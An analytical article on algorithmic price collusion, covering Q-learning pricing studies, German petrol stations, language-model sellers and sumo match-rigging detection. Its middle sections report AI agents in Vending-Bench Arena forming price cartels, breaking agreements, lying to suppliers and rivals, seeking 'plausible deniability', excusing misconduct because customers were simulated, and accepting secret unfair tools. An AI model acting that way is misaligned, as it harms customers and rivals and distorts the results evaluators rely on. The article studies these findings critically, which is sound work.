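After a small forced price cut, both sellers then charged even less than the cut price. Calvano and colleagues argue that this makes sense as a punishment, and that a system drifting mechanically back to its resting point would not do it. They use a common definition in economics, under which high prices are collusive only if a scheme of rewards and punishments sustains them.

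### Strategy or mistake

Critics have a simpler explanation: the programs never properly discover that undercutting is profitable. In their 2023 paper *Artificial Intelligence*, Abada and Lambin simulated algorithms that operate batteries and concluded that seeming collusion could come from imperfect exploration rather than excessive sophistication.

In Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma, two identical learning algorithms can learn to cooperate without communicating. Suppose they happen to make the same choice in every round. Each scores 3 points when both cooperate and 1 when both defect, so each learns to cooperate. Either could score 5 by defecting alone, but this never happens because their choices always match. Their cooperation doesn't depend on a threat of retaliation, and they would act the same way even if they could not observe each other.

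*Learning to Charge More* (2025) uses mathematical analysis to show that Q-learning sellers can become locked into high prices once they stop experimenting. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) accept that this sort of thing happens. They describe programs that reach high prices even where collusion is impossible by design, and they call such cases spurious.

Another objection is that the original programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, and sometimes millions. If each period lasts five minutes, a million periods take nine and a half years. In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel argue that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's objective. They add that the sellers must commit to the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment, even though the first alternative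 pricing rule outperforms it. They argue that this much synchronisation suggests an explicit agreement between the firms.

Firms could shorten the wait by training their programs in a simulation first, but much of that training would be wasted. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 0.85 to about 0.2. It then climbed back to somewhat below its earlier level in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

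### Tests that separate the explanations

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the same market, then switched off their learning and ran a series of tests on them.

| Test | Expected if sellers deter undercutting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Force one seller to cut its price for one period | The cut does not pay | It did not pay in 92% of pairs |
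| Force one seller to raise its price | The rival has no undercutting to punish | The rival cut its price in 94% of pairs |
| Match a seller with a program that punishes any undercutting forever | The seller keeps its price up | 77% of sellers undercut within four periods |
| Match sellers from different pairs | Prices stay high | The average price rise shrank by 80% |
| Calculate the most profitable plan against the partner's strategy | No plan beats the seller's own | The best plan earned 17.5% more on average |

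The first result confirms the original finding, and the others are evidence, of varying strength, against the idea that the algorithms learned to punish. A price war after a price rise is odd but not decisive, since a strategy might punish any departure from the usual prices. Failure with a new partner isn't decisive either, because two human sellers might also rely on an understanding that a stranger would not share.

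The last test bears most directly on deterrence. An effective threat should make every form of undercutting unprofitable, but this one deterred only a single price cut followed by a return to the old strategy. A seller that planned for its partner's reactions could do much better, though no seller in a real market could calculate such a plan exactly, because that requires the partner's full table of estimates.

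The two teams' figures are hard to reconcile. Calvano and colleagues report that in about half of their sessions both sellers were playing a best response, and that on average a seller gave up only 0.2% of its profit. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found one such pair in 1,024. They think the earlier calculation checked only one price change at a time, so it would have missed longer plans. They also retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule, and the best plan still gained 10.4%. Five pairs is a small sample, and running both calculations on the same trained sellers would settle the matter better.

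The return to high prices is weaker evidence of punishment than it looks. In 89% of the pairs, play ended at the same long-run prices or cycle of prices from all 225 possible starting points. Calvano and colleagues found the same in 92% of their sessions and took it as a sign that cooperation was resilient. But such a pair will return to its old prices after any disturbance, whatever caused it. Even sellers with random tables of estimates returned 70% of the time, compared with 99% for trained ones.

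On balance, the learned price war does discourage a simple price cut, but the evidence that it deters undercutting in general is poor. Buyers pay the higher price whether it comes from deterrence or from a mistake in the algorithms' learning. The cause matters to anyone hoping to lower the price, because a better algorithm may profit from a mistake and so correct it. Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov, in *Collusion by mistake*, found that some more sophisticated algorithms exploit the seemingly collusive ones.

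Whether prices become competitive also depends on the algorithms. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) ran every pairing of seven standard learning algorithms in a market where all customers buy from the cheapest seller. One of them, UCB, favours options that might turn out to be better than they have looked so far. After ten million periods, 20 of the 21 pairings without UCB had reached competitive prices, as had five of the seven with it. When two copies of UCB competed, prices stayed near the highest allowed. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, finds little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

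### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues compared stations' profit margins before and after adoption. They had no list of stations using the software, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how a station set its prices. Margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted the software.

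The gain seems to depend on how the programs interact. If the software had only helped each station judge what its customers would pay, a station that adopted it alone should have gained too.

The data cannot show whether the stations learned to punish price cuts or their programs made matching mistakes, because sales records would look much the same in either case. Calvano and colleagues mention one such mistake, in which a program ignores competitors when it estimates demand. If two rivals raise their prices together, each loses few customers, so each program may underestimate how sensitive its customers are to price.

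In a simulation, a researcher can force a price cut, switch off the learning or introduce an unfamiliar competitor, but market records show only the prices the stations charged, and firms rarely disclose how their software works. The petrol-station results are therefore good evidence that widespread adoption of pricing software weakened competition, but weak evidence about how it did so.

### Language models as sellers

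Language models don't need hundreds of thousands of periods to reach a high price, perhaps because their training data includes a great deal about pricing. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of models set prices with no way to exchange messages. They compared two prompts that asked for long-run profit. One included a warning against anything that would undermine profitability, and the other included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. Prices exceeded the competitive level with both prompts, and were higher with the first. Neither prompt mentioned collusion, so a firm could cause this result without intending to.

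How a firm connects a model to the market can also affect prices. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, models that set a price every period after reading the full price history, including the rival's prices, could keep prices high. Other models received only summaries and, every 25 periods, chose the probabilities with which the program drew the following prices. When these models faced copies of themselves, prices moved towards the competitive level.

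*Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) studied the effect of having another language model improve the sellers' instructions. After each round of simulated markets, this optimiser read both sellers' records and rewrote their shared prompt. By the third round, prices were steadier and each seller's profit was closer to the monopoly level. The effect also appeared in markets that the optimiser had not seen. The final prompt included advice on keeping a stable price difference and avoiding ties.

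However, the sellers' total profit did not change significantly. The improvement in coordination had a *p*-value of 0.03, which would rise to about 0.09 after a standard correction for comparing three rounds with the first. The sellers were also independent only in a loose sense, because they sent no messages but took advice from the same optimiser, which had studied both of them. Tian told the optimiser not to turn the prompt into a secret channel, but even general advice can help two sellers coordinate when each knows that the other will follow it. The same concern would apply to contestants who used the same optimiser in a tournament.

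### More sellers and different sellers

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, placed language models in the market that Calvano and colleagues used. The main model they used as a seller was a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1. They showed each seller up to 100 past rounds and told it to maximise its long-run profit, with a *δ* of 0.95. A run ended when the sellers' prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds in a row, or after 1,000 rounds.

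Two patient sellers settled at an average price of $1.80, 22% above the competitive price of $1.47. Two sellers that cared only about the current round (*δ* = 0) settled at the competitive price. Keppo and colleagues report price rises of 36% with three patient sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five.

These figures understate the effect in the larger markets because they all use the competitive price for two sellers as the benchmark. Adding sellers increases competition, which should lower that benchmark. The last two columns of the table apply the paper's own demand formula to each number of sellers.

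| Sellers | Average price | Published rise | Competitive price for that many sellers | Rise above that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | $1.31 | 15% |

With the corrected benchmark, four sellers raise prices about as much as two, and five sellers still charge well above the competitive level. The five-seller runs never settled, and the price reported for them is the average of the lowest price in the final round, so most of those sellers were charging more. Coordination did become slower and less stable with four and five sellers, as Keppo and colleagues say, but their results do not show that five sellers are enough to restore competition.

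By the same formula, the three-seller price of $2.00 is exactly what a monopolist selling all three products would charge. But $2.00 is also a round number, so the models may have settled on it without calculating that it was the most profitable price.

Differences between the sellers reduced prices in most cases. When a patient seller faced one that cared only about the current round, the price rise fell from 22% to 10%. It fell to 7% when only one of two patient sellers could see the other's past prices. In one typical run, the seller without this information kept its price at $1.60, and the other eventually charged $1.55 to take some of its customers.

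Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program reduced the rise to 2% if the program had stopped learning and 8% if it continued. Keppo and colleagues conclude that a mix of algorithms disrupts collusion. But their Q-learning program had trained with a different partner, and Calvano and colleagues had already shown that Q-learning programs coordinate badly when they have not trained together. The program also had little time to adapt in a run of 1,000 rounds. To separate the effect of a different algorithm from that of a new partner, the experiment would need a comparison with two Q-learning programs that had not trained together.

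Replacing one of the two models with a smaller, 14-billion-parameter version hardly changed the price, which was 21% above the competitive level. DeepSeek made both models by training smaller models on the output of DeepSeek-R1, so this result is weak evidence about models from different developers.

Sellers can charge high prices without colluding successfully. Keppo and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and two patient copies charged an average of $2.31, far above the monopoly price of $1.92. At that price they would lose so many customers that their profit gain, on Calvano and colleagues' scale, would be only about 0.14. The two DeepSeek sellers raised their prices much less, but their gain was about 0.9. Two copies of GPT-5-mini that gave no weight to future rounds charged too little, at $1.05, barely more than their costs. Measuring profits as well as prices makes it clear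 that the newer model was bad at pricing in this market.

The sellers often wrote that they wanted to avoid a price war. Keppo and colleagues rightly treat these remarks as suggestive, since what a model writes may not be what determines its price. The remarks show that the models could describe the logic of tacit collusion without being prompted to. A written ban may not help much, since *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) found that one in the prompt did not reliably stop language-model firms from dividing up markets.

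### Three lemonade stands

In a tournament, the victim of such coordination is usually another contestant rather than a customer. A simple example is the Lemonade Stand Game, which Martin Zinkevich devised for a series of programming tournaments that began around 2010. Each day, three sellers each choose one of 12 spots around an island, arranged like the hours on a clock. A seller's daily score is the sum of the distances to its nearest neighbour in each direction, and the three scores always add up to 24. The game lasts 100 days. The sellers cannot communicate, but after each day they see where everyone stood.

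Suppose A stands at 12 o'clock and B directly opposite at 6 o'clock. The third seller, C, then scores 6 wherever it goes.

| C's position | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 o'clock | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| 5 o'clock | 11 | 7 | 6 |
| 6 o'clock, with B | 6 + 6 | 6 | 6 |

A and B always share 18 points, an average of 9 each, while C gets 6, which is 25% less than an equal share of 8. C can decide how A and B divide their 18 points, but it cannot improve its own score that day.

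Neither partner here can gain by moving away while the other two stay put, whereas a seller in the pricing market is tempted to undercut. The arrangement is therefore a Nash equilibrium of a single day's game and needs no punishment to sustain it. The sellers do have to work out who will pair up with whom. A program can make itself an attractive partner by standing still for several days, so that another can move opposite it. Standing still is a signal, much like the opening moves of the Southampton programs, but it is public and needs no prior arrangement.

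EA², which won the first tournament, took advantage of this. Its designers, who included Nick Jennings of the earlier Southampton team, had it track whether each opponent tended to stand still or follow another player, then choose a partner accordingly. This was not cheating, because the tournament was meant to test how well programs find partners. In a contest meant to measure how well each program plays on its own, the same behaviour would distort the ranking, because a program could lose by being slow to find a partner.

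Learning programs don't always form such alliances, and they failed to in the Matching game. Hughes and colleagues did see alliances form in a simple trading game once the programs could make binding contracts, but that is explicit collusion. In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (2020), Baker trained agents with rewards that depended, to a randomly varying degree, on how well the others did. The agents learned to return favours and form teams, and continued to do so when their rewards were purely selfish again. These experiments suggest that alliances emerge more easily when a deal is safe for both partners, or when training has already tied their rewards to each other's results.

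### From markets to tournaments

Whether the pricing results carry over to a tournament depends largely on how it scores contestants. Profit is an absolute score, so two sellers can both gain. If an evaluator instead ranks only two sellers by which earns more, they tie when both charge $1.80, just as they did at $1.47, and either could take the lead by undercutting the other.

Contestants again have an incentive to collude when many of them compete in separate markets and the evaluator ranks them all by profit. In Keppo and colleagues' market, a seller that settles at $1.80 with its opponent earns about 47% more than one that competes at $1.47. It would rank higher mainly because its opponent also kept its price high, whether the two had learned to punish undercutting or had never discovered that undercutting was profitable.

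Q-learning programs that first meet in a short match have no time to learn to coordinate, but programs that trained together may already be able to. Calvano and colleagues point out that in zero-sum board games, a program can use almost everything it has learned against a new opponent. What it learns about coordinating transfers less well because it depends on the partner. Language models need far less time to coordinate. The pairs of DeepSeek sellers met the test for stable prices after an average of 195 rounds, about the length of a match in Axelrod's first tournament, although the sellers were copies of one model and so not really strangers.

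Finally, contestants must be able to see enough of each other's behaviour to respond to it. An evaluator can hide opponents' names and erase a program's memory between matches, which makes it harder to return a favour in a later match. But players usually have to see each other's moves within a match, and in the Lemonade Stand Game two programs can identify each other as partners from those moves alone.

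## Language-model contestants that can talk to each other

Language models can settle on high prices without exchanging messages, but each must predict what the others will do. If they can write to each other, one can propose a price, say who else has agreed and threaten anyone who undercuts it. Much of the public evidence about such deals comes from Vending-Bench Arena, a contest in which language models run rival vending machines. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, organises the contest.

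The Arena grew out of a single-player test. According to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model in that test starts with $500 and runs one machine for a simulated year. It has to find wholesalers, negotiate by email, order stock, set prices and pay a fee of $2 a day, and its score is its bank balance at the end. In the Arena, each contestant runs its own machine at the same location. Contestants may trade and cooperate, but Andon Labs scores each one individually. They can also email and pay each other, according to the technology site TechFeed. In the July 2026 round, the contestants knew their rivals were AI models but not which ones, because each model used a human alias.

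### Why a price agreement raises every balance

Customers in the Arena almost always buy the cheapest option, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Suppose three machines, A, B and C, sell bottles of water that cost $1.50 each to stock. Customers buy a total of 90 bottles a day if the lowest price is $1.60, and 72 if it is around $2.15. They always choose the lowest price and split evenly between machines that tie for it.

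| Prices | Bottles sold by A, B, C | Daily profit of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| All charge $1.60 | 30, 30, 30 | $3.00, $3.00, $3.00 |
| All charge $2.15 | 24, 24, 24 | $15.60, $15.60, $15.60 |
| A charges $2.14, the others $2.15 | 72, 0, 0 | $46.08, $0, $0 |
| All charge $2.14 | 24, 24, 24 | $15.36, $15.36, $15.36 |

An agreement to charge $2.15 makes each machine about five times as profitable, even though no contestant has found a cheaper supplier or managed stock better. The extra money comes from customers. All three contestants can gain at once because the score is an absolute balance.

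Undercutting by a cent earns A an extra $30.48 on the first day. Whether A profits in the long run depends on how the others respond. If they go back to $1.60, A loses $12.60 for every day of the price war, so three days wipe out the gain. If they only match A's price of $2.14, A loses 24 cents a day and stays ahead for 127 days, so a mild response gives cartel members more reason to cheat.

Contestants can also divide up the products, so that only one sells water and only one sells crisps. A contestant who breaks the agreement then has to stock somebody else's product, which is easier for the others to notice than a one-cent price change.

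### Cartels from February to June

In an early 2026 round, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 played against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.5. Inc. reports that Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel and told one rival that it was already coordinating with "Owen Johnson", the alias of GPT-5.2. This was a sensible way to recruit because a contestant that raises its price alone loses its customers. The price of water rose to $3 (Manthorpe, 2026, *Claude Opus 4.6*).

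The balance of just over $8,000 that Futurism gives for Opus 4.6 is an average of five single-player runs, in which the model had no competitors to collude with. The cartel therefore did not contribute to that balance.

Opus 4.8, which Andon Labs tested in May, took part in price-fixing and market division, though less often than earlier Claude models. In one run it considered whether another contestant might report it for collusion. It noted that the simulation had a tool for reporting "unfair behavior" but saw no rule against coordinating prices, so it agreed to the deal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It later wrote that the collusion had "held perfectly". When a rival cut its prices, Opus 4.8 threatened a price war that it and its partner could better afford.

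Opus 4.8 also priced a Coke well above its competitors and refused to lower the price after sales stopped, calling this "premium positioning". This was a mistake, though from the prices alone it might look like a cartel member following a price agreement. Opus 4.8 finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7.

In June, Andon Labs ran five Arena games between Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that only Fable 5 initiated collusion. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude, but GPT-5.5 never did. Early in one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in that run, it considered offering a rival a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability".

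Andon Labs also compared the two Claude models in other, unpublished business simulations. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about one time in ten, so the results suggest a difference but don't establish one. Part of the gap may also come from Fable 5 sending about six times as many emails to other agents, which would have helped it find partners. Andon Labs argues that this can't be the whole explanation, because Fable 5's rate of emails about coordination was still more than double Opus 4.8's after adjusting for the total number sent.

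### The $2.15 floor

The contestants in the July round were GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All three were paying $1.50 for a bottle. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15 and promised that they would all sell out at a profit within a couple of days. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

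Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, according to a Ukrainian version of the TechCrunch story by Sizov (2026). Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but decided not to report it, reasoning that Sol had competed and had not committed fraud. It then matched the price of $2.14. In response, Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded that Opus 5 be fined or disqualified for breaking an agreement that Sol had broken first. Management sent the same reply to every complaint and never intervened.

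Opus 5 gave the mild response in the example above. If prices had stayed at $2.14, each contestant would have kept almost all of the cartel's profit, and customers would have saved a cent. An evaluator who saw only that the agreement had collapsed might wrongly conclude that competition had returned.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 played six Arena games, so it broke almost two truces per game on average. These counts aren't enough to judge how trustworthy each model was, because they depend on how many truces it joined. A model that breaks 11 out of 12 is much less trustworthy than one that breaks 11 out of 50. The counts do show that the contestants kept making deals after earlier ones had failed.

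Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which covers a round held in September, notes that Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games in an earlier round. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about 30 times, rejected it every time and took part in no cartels in its four games. Its opponents, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, took part in none either. If the change of round made no difference, the chance that all six games with cartels would fall in the earlier round would be 1 in 210. The new opponents may have contributed to the change, but Opus 5.5 had many occasions to consider a deal.

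The September models did not compete honestly in other respects. All three lied to suppliers, and Grok 4.7 lied to its rivals as well.

### What a broken agreement does to the ranking

Reports about these rounds sometimes mix up the two kinds of score. TechRepublic, for instance, presents Opus 5's single-player average of $11,182 as a competition result. The table gives both scores for the models that played in July and September, except Kimi K3, which averaged about $3,200 in the Arena.

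| Model | Arena round | Single-player balance | Arena balance | Arena as share of single-player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | $9,619 | About $7,400 | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | $11,182 | About $7,000 | 63% |
| GPT-6 Sol | September | $14,428 | $10,530 | 73% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | $9,235 | $8,094 | 88% |
| Grok 4.7 | September | $10,537 | $7,930 | 75% |

Sol and Opus 5, which colluded in July, kept no more of their single-player balances than the September models, which did not collude. A cartel that worked well should have reduced its members' losses from competition. The comparison is rough because the models and opponents differed, but it shows no sign that the July contestants made a lasting cartel profit.

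A failed cartel can still distort the ranking, possibly more than a successful one. When all three contestants in the example keep to $2.15, each gains the same amount and their order stays the same. Their balances are too high to compare with those from a round without a cartel, but the contestants can still be compared with each other. When A breaks the agreement, it pulls $46 ahead of each partner in a single day. Nine such days would put A about $415 ahead, roughly the gap between Sol and Opus 5 in the July averages.

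That does not mean Sol won by cheating. Opus 5 broke far more agreements and finished second. Sol also led despite paying customers $655 in refunds, while Opus 5 paid $8.54 over its six games. The gap between them may be mostly luck. Andon Labs gives Opus 5's single-player average a margin of $2,094 either way, and nothing suggests that Arena games are more predictable. A few days of being undercut is a much weaker explanation for Kimi K3 finishing nearly $4,000 behind.

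A partial cartel, by contrast, can help the contestant who stays out. If A and B promise each other to charge $2.15 and C makes no promise, C can charge $2.14 and take every customer while A and B keep their word. In the prisoner's dilemma tournament, the Southampton programs accidentally gave some outsiders a similar advantage. A partial cartel may also have helped GPT-5.5 in the June round, where it refused every invitation to collude and finished ahead of Fable 5, which initiated all the collusion and finished last. But GPT-5.5 also overtook Fable 5 in the single-player results in Petersson (2026), *Vending-Bench*, a conference talk by Andon Labs' co-founder, so better management is enough to explain why it finished ahead in June.

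Whether these distortions matter depends on what the Arena is supposed to measure. Running a business could include persuading rivals to trust an agreement and judging when to trust them. If so, the final balance measures the right thing, although it combines those abilities with stock control and purchasing. The single-player test is a better way to find out which model manages a shop best.

Running more games would reduce the effect of luck but not the distortion from collusion. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) found high variance in the original single-player version, in which every model had some runs that went badly wrong after it forgot an order or misread a delivery schedule. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games in September. If three models were equally good, one of them would still win at least three games out of four a third of the time, so the number of wins is weak evidence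 by itself that GPT-6 Sol is the best. Its lead of more than $2,400 in average balance and its better single-player score are stronger evidence.

### Sellers in an auction

Every Arena contestant can send messages, so the contest cannot show how much the messages contribute. A study by Agrawal and colleagues (2025) compared double auctions with and without messages. In a double auction, sellers post the prices they will accept and buyers post the prices they will pay, and a trade takes place when the prices meet. Sellers can profit if they all refuse to go below a certain price, but the first seller to go lower is sure of a sale.

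Agrawal and colleagues used language models as sellers and found that those that could message each other directly were more inclined to collude. This tendency also varied with the model, oversight, and pressure from a superior who wanted results urgently. The effect of messages fits the vending machine example, where a seller that raises its price alone loses its customers, so it needs some assurance that the others will follow.

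### Accepting a secret advantage

The Arena models thought of collusion themselves or heard of it from a rival. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, used two four-player games to test whether models would accept a means of colluding when offered one. In Liar's Bar, a player puts one to three cards face down and claims that they match a target card. Only the next player may challenge the claim, and whoever loses a challenge runs a greater risk of elimination. In Cleanup, players collect apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans the river. Players can also freeze a neighbour for five steps.

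Zeng and Rudzicz offered a model either a private message channel or a strategic hint, and told it that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players. A model that accepted had to choose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed. Refusing carried no penalty. In Liar's Bar, the hint given to both partners was never to challenge each other.

In Liar's Bar, as in bridge and poker, private messages are valuable because they let partners share information about hidden cards. Suppose the deck contains six target cards. If a player holds two and a partner reports holding three more, only one is left, so an opponent who claims to be playing two must be lying. The promise not to challenge is less valuable because it protects a player only if the partner sits in the next seat.

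Ten of the 12 models accepted both tools in at least 98% of offers. Zeng and Rudzicz then ran one control without the instruction to maximise survival and points, and another in which they offered tools that were openly available to everyone. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the message channel and the second is for the hint, except in the last column, which covers the two openly available tools, a strategic analysis and strategic guidance.

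| Model | Unfair tools | Unfair tools, no instruction to maximise | Fair tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight models | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100%, 98% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 14% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100%, 100% | 68%, 24% | 96%, 95% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

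The seven open-weight models accepted every tool, so their 100% acceptance rate is little evidence of a tendency to collude. They may accept any tool they are offered. Only Qwen2.5-72B accepted the fair tools and refused the others, which is consistent with choosing on the basis of fairness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused them all, including the fair ones.

Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both changed their answers when Zeng and Rudzicz described the secret tools in neutral language, without calling them unfair. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel in 58% of offers and the hint in 90%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel every time and the hint in 49% of offers. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted under neutral wording.

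Zeng and Rudzicz conclude that a model that refuses an offer labelled as unfair may still accept the same capability when it is described neutrally. They are right, and this matters in practice because a rival proposing a deal is unlikely to call it unfair. But the neutral wording also gave the models less information, so accepting the offer does not necessarily show that they abandoned a principle. A person might likewise turn down a tool after hearing that it harms others, but accept it when nobody mentions harm.

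Accepting a tool did not always lead to an alliance. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 nearly always chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as their partner for the hint, even though the candidates were listed in random order. Because Claude refused every invitation, only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers of the hint and 5% of DeepSeek-R1's ended with a working tool.

Zeng and Rudzicz tested the tools in play with only four small models, of seven or eight billion parameters each, and three random seeds. The partners coordinated against the other players, which produced lasting gaps in their scores compared with games in which nobody had a tool. The tools can therefore work, but the experiment did not measure how much a stronger model would gain from one, and it included none of the models that refused the unfair offer.

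### Instructions, missing rules and simulated customers

The obvious defence of the Arena models is that they did what they were told. Manthorpe reports that Opus 4.6 was instructed to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance. Petersson argued in his 2026 talk that the test creates an incentive for misconduct without asking for it, just as people who get away with tax fraud end up with more money. That fairly describes an ordinary profit target, but a model could reasonably read "whatever it takes" as permission for misconduct.

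The secret-tool experiments give partial support to both sides. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 accepted the hint much less often without the instruction to maximise, so the wording of a goal can matter a great deal. Gemini 2.5 Flash and most of the open-weight models accepted it just as often with or without the instruction. Opus 5.5 is evidence that a competitor in the Arena can decline every deal, although it earned less money on its own than Opus 5.

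The goal also affects which kind of collusion makes sense. Under Andon Labs' published instructions for the single-player test, a model's goal is to maximise its own balance. TechRepublic describes the aim of the July contest as making more money than the other models. A contestant whose only goal is to beat its rivals gains nothing from an agreement that everyone keeps, but it gains a lot from proposing one and then breaking it. Sol's conduct fits that goal, but it also fits an attempt to earn more, since its rivals did not punish it with a long price war.

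A second defence is that the Arena's rules allowed cooperation. Andon Labs tells readers that agents may collaborate and trade, and Opus 4.8 went ahead with a cartel after finding no rule against it. The people running the game also offered the secret tools, and a contestant might take that offer as approval. The Arena's expectations are less clear than those of a football league, where two clubs that agreed on a result could not claim to have misunderstood the league. Andon Labs reports price cartels as misconduct but counts the profits from them in the ranking.

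The models often knew they were in a simulation, and some used this as an excuse. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". A model that colludes for this reason might behave better with real customers, so Arena results are uncertain evidence about real markets. Refusals are uncertain evidence too. Opus 4.8 once turned down a deal because it was "probably against the rules", and Andon Labs thinks the model's good conduct came mainly from fear of penalties.

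This uncertainty does not make the ranking reliable. Whatever Sol believed about its simulated customers, its cheaper bottle of water took sales from Opus 5 and changed the balances that Andon Labs published, which people use to compare models.

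## Detecting collusion from results and records

Andon Labs could read the messages between contestants in its vending-machine competition. Most organisers have much less evidence, often only a table of results. Duggan and Levitt used results alone to find match-rigging in Japanese professional sumo (*Winning Isn't Everything*, 2002), nine years before phone messages proved it.

### The eighth win in sumo

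The 66 wrestlers in sumo's top ranks each fight 15 bouts in a tournament. A wrestler with at least eight wins moves up the rankings, and one with fewer moves down. Most extra wins are worth about three places, but the eighth is worth about 11. Duggan and Levitt estimate that each place is worth roughly $3,000 a year. A wrestler who enters the last day with seven wins and seven losses therefore has about $33,000 at stake, while an opponent who already has eight wins gives up only about $10,000 by losing. Any side payment between those amounts leaves both better off.

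Duggan and Levitt examined about 32,000 sumo bouts from 1989 to 2000. If all wrestlers were equally good and every bout was honest, 19.6% of wrestlers would finish with seven wins and 19.6% with eight. The actual figures were 12.2% and 26.0%. Wrestlers who needed an eighth win on the last day, against opponents who did not, won about 25 percentage points more often than expected. The excess was about 15 points on day 14 and 11 on day 13, and there was none on day 11. If each wrestler has an even chance in an honest bout and the opponent always loses a rigged one, a 75% win rate means half of these last-day bouts were rigged.

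But a wrestler with more at stake may simply try harder, so Duggan and Levitt looked for patterns that rigging would produce and extra effort would not. One of their tests uses stables, the groups in which wrestlers live and train.

| Situation | Result | Could effort explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Next meeting after a wrestler won the bout he needed | He lost about 10 points more often than in the pair's earlier meetings | Not easily |
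| Next meeting after he lost the bout he needed | Little change | Yes |
| Tournaments during press coverage of match-rigging | The excess disappeared | Not easily, but there were only three |
| Opponent in the running for a prize | The excess disappeared | Yes, because the opponent would also try harder |
| Stables whose wrestlers did well in other such bouts against each other | The excess was larger | Not easily |

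The best evidence of rigging is the drop in a wrestler's win rate when he next meets the same opponent. Trying hard to win in March wouldn't explain losing to that opponent in May, but owing him a favour would. Results were back to normal by the pair's second meeting afterwards. Duggan and Levitt estimate that wrestlers repaid about two-thirds of the extra wins by losing the next match. They suspect that cash paid for the rest, though match results cannot confirm this.

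Pairs who had met more often in the previous year showed no larger excess, contrary to the prediction that frequent contact would make a deal easier to enforce.

### What the phone messages confirmed

In February 2011, messages on phones that police had seized in a gambling investigation proved that some wrestlers had rigged bouts. The Japan Sumo Association cancelled its spring tournament and sanctioned 23 people. Hori and Iwamoto, in *Match-Rigging in Professional Sumo*, then repeated the earlier analysis on newer results. The table shows the last-day excess for wrestlers in the top two divisions, excluding the stars, with 95% ranges calculated from the published standard errors.

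| Period | Excess wins on the last day | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| January 1989 to January 2000 | 27 points | 23 to 32 |
| March 2000 to January 2011 | 11 points | 6 to 16 |
| May 2011 to July 2012 | 7 points | −8 to 21 |

The middle row is a test on fresh data, in which the pattern survived but was much weaker. Hori and Iwamoto conclude that rigging disappeared after the scandal in any form that statistics can detect. That is true, but eight tournaments are too few to show much, since the range for the last period includes both zero and the 11 points of the period before. They also acknowledge that they cannot tell whether rigging ended or was better concealed.

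The messages provided independent evidence for checking the statistical test. From 2000 to 2011, wrestlers who needed the win in the last three days had an excess of 4.5 points when the association later punished neither wrestler, about 12 when it punished one and about 20 when it punished both. The excess was therefore largest among wrestlers the association had linked to rigging by other means. The 4.5 points among unpunished wrestlers could come from undiscovered rigging, extra effort or both.

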